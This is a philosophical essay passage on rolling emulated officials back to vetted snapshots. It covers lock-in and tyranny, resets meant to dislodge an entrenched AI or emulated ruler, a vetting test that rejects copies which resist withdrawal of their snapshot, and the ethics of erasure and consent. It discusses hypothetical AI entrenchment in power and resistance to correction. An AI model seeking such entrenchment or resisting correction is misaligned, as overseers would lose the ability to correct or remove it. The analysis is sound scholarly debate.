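Because the vetted version of an official sets the standard, a dictator's examiners could use rollback to erase improvements as well as harmful drift. If an emulated prison guard vetted for loyalty began to pity the prisoners after eight months, a rollback would end the pity as reliably as it ended the agency head's fondness for a company director.

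Shulman saw that the force of restored copies he described could serve a tyranny as well as a constitution. He imagined one copy for every other resident, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. He considered the "appalling and permanent totalitarianism" that might follow an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons why past regimes didn't last, and resets would remove several of them. Dictators died and their successors changed course, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Soldiers and police joined coups or declined to stop them. Emulated rulers wouldn't age, and guards restored every month would have little time to develop doubts. The paper argues that an institution with such tools could, more likely than not, practically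 eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also argues that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from people.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis which found that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age, so death may matter less than Caplan thinks. Foreign powers could still defeat a regime that didn't dominate the world. A guard's doubts may also come from the snapshot itself, and so would return in every run. But the severe ethical problems of resetting human minds, which the paper acknowledges, would restrain a decent government far more than a tyranny.

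The same stability could protect good institutions. Suppose an emulated election commissioner has shown in thousands of tests that she counts votes honestly whoever is winning. Restoring her every year would protect the count from slow pressure by the party in power, and voters could still replace every politician. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except by a few endorsed routes, such as voting or moral reflection, and adds that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent later. Bostrom and Shulman give another reason for stability, which is that if wars and revolutions came at their usual intervals as measured on the faster timescale of digital minds, an ordinary person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan.

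The rule can protect a constitution or a tyranny, depending largely on what the restored officials enforce. The commissioner enforces a procedure whose result she doesn't choose, while the guard protects the people who approved him. A legislature could test for this difference during vetting by ordering some copies to accept the lawful withdrawal of their own snapshot, and it should reject any candidate who resists.

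That test helps only if the first examiners are honest, which is a reason to be cautious about adopting a permanent rule early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that technology that uses AI to guarantee good principles, such as state sovereignty, could also lock in malicious ones. It may also require suppressing the ability to change an AI system's goals, which people need to correct accidents. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them.

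But waiting can also make agreement harder. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out, as with insuring a house before lightning strikes it. Two parties that each expect to win about half of future elections might agree on a neutral commissioner today, but once one of them is sure of winning, it has less reason to agree. They could get most of the benefit of agreeing early from a rule that expires after ten years unless both renew it.

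Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, proposes using resets for the opposite purpose, to loosen the hold of an AI or emulation that has entrenched itself in power. A regular restart or "enforced amnesia" might make it give up control at intervals, and others could use the gap to stop it from regaining it. The group notes that this fails if the ruler can alter its own design.

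A reset would also fail if the ruler's staff stayed loyal. An emulated dictator restored to an earlier state would still have the same ambitions and secret police, and could read a handover record about the opposition. On the earlier illustrative figures, it would regain full effectiveness in twenty days. A reset weakens a ruler only when somebody outside the ruler's control holds the snapshot and the opposition is organised enough to act within those few weeks.

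Formation Research's other suggestion, an entity designed to stop working after a limited time, seems more useful for emulated officials. The law could limit each snapshot to ten runs, after which the certificate system would reject it. The lobbyist's chance of finding a working approach would fall from 64% to 40%, and the agency would have to find a different person at least once a decade. A tyrant could repeal the limit, but would have to do it openly.

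## Deciding whether an official's experience may be erased

Even a law that retired each snapshot after ten yearly runs would erase ten years of experience. Some people would say that the technicians had killed ten officials, and others that one official had lost her memory ten times. Writers on copied minds disagree in much the same way, and their views have different implications for how long a run should be and what technicians should do with the official when it ends.

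A legislator who doubts that software feels anything may still have to justify erasing an emulated official's experience. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, are more cautious. They suggest that it is reasonable to give such an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They also suggest that it is unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. They argue that even a 1% chance would call for a justification, because airlines and drinks companies are not allowed to impose risks that large.

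### Rollback as killing

Bradley and Saad's argument centres on an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company blends brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one mind, trains it for millions of subjective years until it thinks coherently, then tests and corrects it until it seems safe. Even when Emma behaves as intended, the company regularly erases her memory so she can't form subversive plans. It also often rolls her back to an earlier state, because she does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

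Of the ten wrongs Bradley and Saad think the company does to Emma, destruction is the most serious for a rollback rule. Making one usable Emma involves creating and deleting many others, and common sense holds that destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is some special excuse, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject that excuse because deleting Emma for fear she might become dangerous is like assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities, and because the company created the danger. A legislature is in a similar position with a drifted official, who is dangerous mainly because the legislature gave her power. It could take that power away without altering her mind.

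It is less clear whether a rollback destroys anybody. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some memory erasure, and their charge concerns copies that the company deletes entirely, "leaving no remnant of the past person". The successor would have woken in exactly the same state if the run had never happened, which counts against the view that rollback is memory loss and the successor is the remnant. A patient with amnesia still has the brain that lived through the missing year.

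That reason for calling rollback a killing looks strong, but it may apply too widely. Suppose a drug returned a living patient's brain to its exact state an hour earlier. Nothing in the patient would come from the missing hour either, yet hardly anyone would say that a person had died. Technicians could do the same to an emulation by changing each connection back to its earlier strength instead of loading a file. The result would be identical, so it would be odd if a charge of murder depended on the method.

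Bradley and Saad also object to stunting, which means holding back someone's abilities for other people's benefit, and they deny that letting the person develop later makes up for it. The objection applies to rollback even if the official survives. An agency head who is rolled back every year for twenty years never develops beyond the first year in office.

### Rollback as a forgotten night

The best-known comparison on the other side comes from Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagines an emulation deciding whether to make a copy that would probably fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse because they would see the copy's end as death. Others would find it little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what happened after the copying. Hanson expected the relaxed attitude to spread because emulations that held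 it would take more of the profitable gambles.

This is a prediction about which attitude will become common, not a reason to think the attitude is correct. Creatures selected for not minding death would also say they didn't mind it. Shulman repeats the comparison to a forgotten night out and attributes it to views that emphasise psychological similarity. His example is an emulation replaced by a copy made the night before, but it is much harder to see the loss of a year's memories that way.

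Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, about 40% thought the traveller dies and 35% thought the traveller survives. We can infer little about rollback from either result, because the traveller arrives remembering everything up to the moment of stepping into the machine, while a rolled-back official loses all memories formed since the snapshot.

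The closest real case involves a sleeping pill. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described taking pills that left him awake for an hour and then erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour, he said, he was on a "psychological branch-line", continuous with his past self but not with the man who would wake up in the morning. Forming an intention for the next day was therefore not enough, so he had to write himself a letter as if to someone else, and he once found such a letter under his razor.

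The pills were part of an argument that a branch line is much less bad than it seems. In the main example, a faulty machine scans a traveller and fatally damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live on Earth while his copy continues his life on Mars. Parfit argued that the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, because the copy has nearly everything that matters in surviving. An official facing a rollback might take some comfort from that, since her successor will love the same people and care about the same work. But Parfit's traveller loses only a few days, and the argument gets weaker as the branch line grows longer.

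### A loss that grows with the run

In the passages that Shulman quotes, Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or keeping a belief, and it can be stronger or weaker. Continuity is a chain of days, each strongly connected to the next. A woman of eighty may be continuous with the girl she was at eight but share hardly any direct links with her.

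Jeff McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that how bad a death is depends both on how much good the victim's future would have held and on how strongly the victim would have been connected to the later self who enjoyed it. He calls the result the victim's time-relative interest in living. It explains why many people think a twenty-year-old's death is worse than a newborn's. The newborn loses more years but has few ties to the adult it would have become.

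A rollback takes away the official's own future and offers her successor's as a substitute. The more the two still share, the better the substitute. If, for illustration, an official keeps 95% of her connections to the snapshot each year, she and her successor will have lost about 0.01% of what they shared after one day, 5% after a year and about 40% after ten years.

Ordinary connections lead from a person to the later self who remembers her, while the official and her successor are connected only because both descend from the snapshot. Links through a shared past probably still count for something. If they counted for nothing, Parfit would have been about to die every time he took a pill, and he would have had no more reason to care about the man who woke in his bed than about a neighbour, which is very hard to believe. But these links may count for less than ordinary ones, in which case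 5% is an underestimate.

### When the erased year was part of a story

Other philosophers think that what matters in a life depends on how its parts fit together. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people become persons by understanding their experiences as parts of one unfolding story. David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that later events can change how good earlier ones were for someone, so that a misfortune does less damage to a life as a whole if the person learned from it.

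The mine inspector ignored an anonymous warning, four miners died, and she spent the rest of the year learning from it. If technicians restore the snapshot, the person who learned from those deaths is gone. Her restored successor can read about what happened and may even reach the same policy, but she can't come to terms with a mistake she doesn't remember making.

On this account, the length of a run is a poor guide to how much a rollback would destroy. Erasing three routine years might matter less than erasing the four months after the accident, and a rollback in the middle of a project does more damage than one after it ends. A legislature therefore has a reason to let an official finish a major inquiry before a rollback, despite the risk that a minister will abuse the delay.

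### A day, a year and ten years

| How one sees rollback | One day erased | One year erased | Ten years erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends a person | A killing, though the victim had only a day of her own | A killing | A killing of someone with a decade of her own |
| It is amnesia | Like a forgotten night | Like losing a year to a head injury | A disabling loss |
| Connections weaken by 5% a year | About 0.01% of the tie to the successor | 5% | 40% |
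| Life stories matter | Usually nothing, unless it was an important day | Often a chapter | Much of an adult life |

Erasing ten years is a grave loss in every row, while erasing one day is a small loss in three of the four. Few people would want to stop someone from volunteering for a task that ended in a forgotten day. The rows differ most on erasing one year, roughly the length that the interval calculation favours.

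Shorter runs make each loss smaller but may not reduce the overall wrong, because over ten years in office the law erases ten years of experience whatever the interval. At the illustrative 5% each, ten yearly rollbacks add up to losses of 50%, against 40% for a single rollback after ten years. If rollback kills, shorter runs are worse, because there are ten deaths instead of one. They also raise a problem for the amnesia view. If forgetting one day is trivial, then forgetting each of 3,650 days in a row seems trivial too, and an official reset every night would have lost nothing important in a decade.

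On the illustrative figures for relearning and drift, monthly rollbacks would also lose about two-thirds of the official's output.

### Whether a forgotten experience still counts

In another of Parfit's cases, you wake up in hospital and can't remember why you are there. Either you had hours of agonising surgery without an anaesthetic yesterday and were then given a drug that made you forget it, or you are due to have the surgery today. Parfit claims that you have reason to hope it was yesterday. Savulescu points out in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* that something similar happens in real operations. Some patients partly or fully wake during surgery and feel pain and fear, but can't move or speak because of a muscle-blocking drug. An anaesthetist who notices can give midazolam or propofol so that the patient won't remember.

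In Parfit's surgery case, a patient who can't remember whether a painful operation has already happened hopes that it was yesterday. The patient mostly wants the pain to be over, so this hope gives little reason to think that a forgotten experience hardly matters. Moller (2020), in *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of their Occurrence*, describes the attitude behind the case as a strong wish for painful experiences to be in our past and pleasant ones in our future. You would presumably prefer yesterday's surgery to today's even if you remembered every minute of it.

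A hospital that replaced its anaesthetics with a cheap drug that only erased memories would horrify most people, including those who expected to remember nothing. If forgotten pain didn't count, there would be nothing wrong with the switch. Giving the drug to someone who has already woken during surgery can still be a kindness, since some patients, Savulescu notes, develop post-traumatic stress disorder from the memory. The drug prevents that later harm but doesn't undo the pain. Savulescu asks whether such patients are owed compensation, and whether doctors should discuss the drugs with patients before surgery.

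An agency can't excuse a miserable run by saying that the official will forget it. It is some consolation that a rollback can't undo a happy year either, because the official enjoyed it when she lived it. A toddler's good afternoon is worth having in the same way, even though the child won't remember it as an adult.

The hospital case also shows that it matters whom a legislature asks. A successor who learns that her predecessor had a terrible year may feel sorry, but she will mainly be glad it isn't ahead of her. If the agency wants to know how bad its runs are, it should ask officials during them, and not take a successor's contentment on her first morning as evidence that the runs are fine.

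### Agreeing beforehand and objecting afterwards

The candidate agrees to the rule before technicians save the snapshot, so every successor started from it remembers agreeing. By the end of a run, the official may have changed her mind, and the technicians then have to decide whether to follow her earlier agreement or her current wishes.

One of Parfit's examples fits this closely. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the older man as only his corrupted later self. Years later the older man asks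 her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel unable to, because only the young man could release her from the promise, and he is gone.

A candidate could say the same to the examiners about the official she may become, and the comparison fits better the more she drifts. But if drift can turn her into a different person, the candidate was agreeing to somebody else's erasure. The official also has more to lose than the older Russian, who keeps his mind and memories and loses only some land that he would never have had without the young man's family. If she loses the argument, she loses a whole year's experience, and perhaps her life.

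The dispute about advance directives in dementia raises the same problem. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin thought that if Margo had signed a document while she was well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness, doctors should respect it. People care about how their lives go as a whole as well as how each day feels, and in his view only the earlier Margo could judge what her life as a whole should be like.

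Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*, that healthy people cannot easily imagine what their lives with dementia will be like, and that many don't care about the shape of their lives in the way Dworkin assumes. She thought a contented patient's present interests should weigh heavily against an old directive. She had suggested earlier, drawing on Parfit, that the patient might not be the person who signed it.

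Dresser's argument favours the objecting official, and Dworkin's gives the rule only limited support. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the capacity for the kind of choice that autonomy protects. The official at the end of a run can still make such choices, and she knows far more than the candidate did about what is at stake. A legislature could rely on Dworkin only if it treated drift as a form of incapacity. That might be right for an official who can no longer take in criticism because of flattery, but it would be alarming to assume this of every official who wants to keep a year of her life.

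A better model may be the Ulysses contract, named after the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Some people with bipolar disorder ask doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time, and Dutch law provides for such statements. These patients remember the episode and can later say whether they are glad they were treated, but an official who objected to a rollback could not, because the rollback would erase their memory of objecting.

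### Consent that somebody else has arranged

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They add that consent does not reliably protect even a mind as capable as a human adult, especially when somebody has engineered the consent or when an unusually compliant individual is copied many times to meet demand for compliance.

Examiners could engineer consent without editing anybody's brain. They might interview ten thousand candidates and appoint the one who minds erasure least. They might also pick the weekly saved state from when she felt most generous, so that her consent to a hundred runs would depend on her mood that week. The examiners would do this partly for good reasons, because an official who accepts the rule is less likely to resist it.

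Bradley and Saad raise three further difficulties. Consent has to come before the process that produces it, which is impossible if training made Emma willing. It also has to be informed, but testers constantly deceive Emma. Finally, her mind changes so much that agreeing at one point doesn't show that she still agrees later. They draw a comparison with medicine, where doctors should apply a much stricter standard of consent to donating a kidney to a stranger than to routine treatment, because the donor doesn't benefit.

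The first difficulty doesn't apply to the official, because she was an adult with her own values before she was scanned. The second is serious if the examiners use staged bribes and simulated agencies, although they can tell the candidate beforehand that they do. The third remains. Some deception may be unavoidable in testing, but none is needed about the rollback itself.

Candidates could give better informed consent if they heard from officials who had faced a rollback. Examiners could let test copies live through a simulated year and then ask each one, on its last evening, whether it still accepts the rule. Suppose that 70 out of 100 object. A candidate who reads their reasons and still agrees has made a much better informed choice than one who only tried to imagine that evening. But the examiners would have to create 100 people for this test and then decide what to do with the 70 who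 had asked to go on living.

Bradley and Saad would still object. They think a person should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them, and that treatment she once endorsed can become wrong if she comes to reject it. Rollbacks are meant to prevent changes in an official's values from building up in office. No wording in the original contract will fully answer this objection unless technicians can move the official elsewhere with her new values intact.

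### Storing the official instead of deleting her

In a rollback, the agency removes the outgoing official from office, installs a successor started from the vetted snapshot, and deletes the outgoing official's mind. These acts could be done separately. The first two protect the public from drift, and deletion adds fairly little to that protection. Deletion does keep secrets safe, save money, and prevent the awkwardness of having several people with the same name and childhood.

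The obvious alternative to erasing an official's experience is to archive it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of an advanced AI system whenever an instance ends, so that people could later revive it and give it a better existence. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget for running a system on this might be reasonable. In 2025, Anthropic made a related commitment to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

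Where storing every end state is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping enough information to work it out again. For an emulated official, that would mean keeping the snapshot and a log of everything she saw and heard. This could cost less, but rebuilding her would involve running the whole year again. They believe that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so on their view, rebuilding her after a miserable year would create a second year of misery.

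The stored official experiences nothing during indefinite storage. If nobody ever restarts her, it is hard to see how storage differs from a painless death, except that it lets other people avoid thinking of it as one. If somebody does restart her, it is more like waking from a long coma. So the archive's value to her depends on how likely a restart is and what sort of life would follow. A file with a 90% chance of a decent retirement is worth nearly as much to her as the retirement. A file that a government keeps only because nobody wants to delete it may be worth almost nothing to her.

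Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. They ask how developers would decide when to make one, and what would stop anyone from eventually destroying it. Under a rollback rule, the end of each run is an obvious time to make the backup. To protect it, a legislature could set a restart date in law and pay for the official's retirement in advance. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, and a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, retirement at full speed would require a fund of about 33 years' running costs for every run. Retirement at one-hundredth of full speed would require only a third of a year's full-speed costs, but the official would experience about three and a half days in each calendar year, and her living friends would grow old within one of her subjective years.

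They also warn that backups reduce destruction by increasing wrongful creation. That worry seems weaker here than in Emma's case, since each successor wakes up to a job she wanted and a life she presumably finds worth living. But after ten runs there would be ten retired officials and one serving, all with an equal claim to the original person's house, savings and marriage. The contract should settle these claims before the scan, because afterwards nobody could settle them for everyone.

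### What retirement, pay and refusal cost in safety

An official who expects to be restarted has something to look forward to, which gives her a reason to behave well but also a reason to take bribes. Under a strict rollback rule, she has little use for money she will forget. If she retires with her memory intact, a company can promise to pay her five years later, and she will remember to collect. The usual remedies for living officials, such as bans on working for firms they regulated, would be needed again. A retired official also knows her successor better than any lobbyist does, so her letters and visits to the office would have to go through the same checks as a secret message.

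Delaying the restart helps with some of this. By the time the agency revives the official, her confidential information may be out of date, and the director she was fond of may have left the industry. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest preserving copies of AI systems that developers restrict for public safety, so that the systems could be compensated later, when intense safety measures are no longer needed. A twenty-year delay would protect the agency better than a five-year one, but her spouse might die before she is revived.

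Paying the official more is simpler, but whether this compensates her depends on who receives the money. If rollback ends a person, paying her successor doesn't compensate her. Bradley and Saad likewise say that pleasure in one life can't offset harm in another. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. The agency should therefore pay the official during the run, or keep the money for her archived self. An extra month of holiday at the end of each run, after her powers have lapsed, would be a safe form of pay, though she would lose the memory of that too.

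A right to refuse erasure is compatible with the rule if it doesn't include a right to stay in office. The law could let the official retire with her experience intact, on her last day or any day before it, and start her successor whatever she chose. This would also help protect an inspector whose minister wants to erase her because she has discovered his leak, since she could resign at once and remember everything. But an official who is hiding a crime could retire before an audit, so prosecutors would need the power to question her afterwards.

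Each successor should have the same right on her first morning. The technicians should tell her how many runs there have been and what has happened to the people she loves, and ask again whether she wants the job. If she doesn't, the agency has created someone for a job she won't do, and it owes her a retirement.

With all of these rights in place, the rule starts to look like ordinary rotation among people who are copies of one another. The agency gives up secrecy, some money and the protection that forgetting offered against delayed bribes, but it still gets a vetted official in the post every year. Someone who is fairly sure that rollback is only amnesia may think the agency gives up too much. A less demanding arrangement, with archiving and a short list of reasons for a restart, would probably satisfy them.

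### Friends, families and other hard jobs

An official can agree to forget, but usually nobody asks the people she will forget. Suppose that when examiners save the snapshot, the agency head is married to a biological man of fifty. Every January she is restored from the snapshot and comes home expecting him to be fifty. After fifteen yearly runs he is sixty-five and remembers fifteen years of marriage that she does not. If her mother dies in the third year, someone has to tell her again after each later rollback, and she grieves as if for the first time.

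Clive Wearing, an English musician who lost the ability to form lasting memories after a brain infection in 1985, would greet his wife after a few minutes' absence as joyfully as if they had been apart for years. His wife has written about how much love remained and how hard his condition was to live with. The official's family would have it much easier, because she would remember everything normally for a year at a time, but they would also know that someone had chosen to erase her memories.

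Friends made during the run are in a stranger position, because the official they know is still in office but has no memory of them. An official who knows this in advance may avoid making friends. The agency might welcome that, but loneliness could change her too. Appointing only people without close families would prevent some suffering, but it would exclude most of the population, including many people whose judgement the agency might want. Retiring the current version of the official instead of erasing it does more for the family than any other remedy, but it leaves her spouse with two versions of her, one retired and the other just back at work.

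Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that people in other roles accept heavy burdens for the public. Soldiers risk their lives, their families suffer without having agreed to it, and an army doesn't let soldiers who change their minds leave mid-battle. Undercover police officers may miss years of their children's lives. If a candidate understands the rule and thinks the office is worth it, her choice deserves to be taken seriously, and it would be condescending to assume she can't mean it.

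The size of the burden makes this difficult. American troops in Iraq died at a rate of about four per thousand a year in the early years of the war. A legislator who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a rollback kills someone would be asking an official to accept a yearly risk about 25 times as large. Even at 1%, Bradley and Saad's low estimate, the risk would be more than twice the soldiers', though the official, unlike a soldier, leaves behind someone who can carry on with her work.

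An army sends soldiers into danger because it sees no safer way to win, but a legislature that wants to keep power from changing its officials can appoint a new person every few years, which takes nobody's memories away. To justify erasing an official's experience, the legislature would have to show that restoring her to the snapshot protects the public much better than replacing her, and that deleting the experienced version protects the public much better than storing it.
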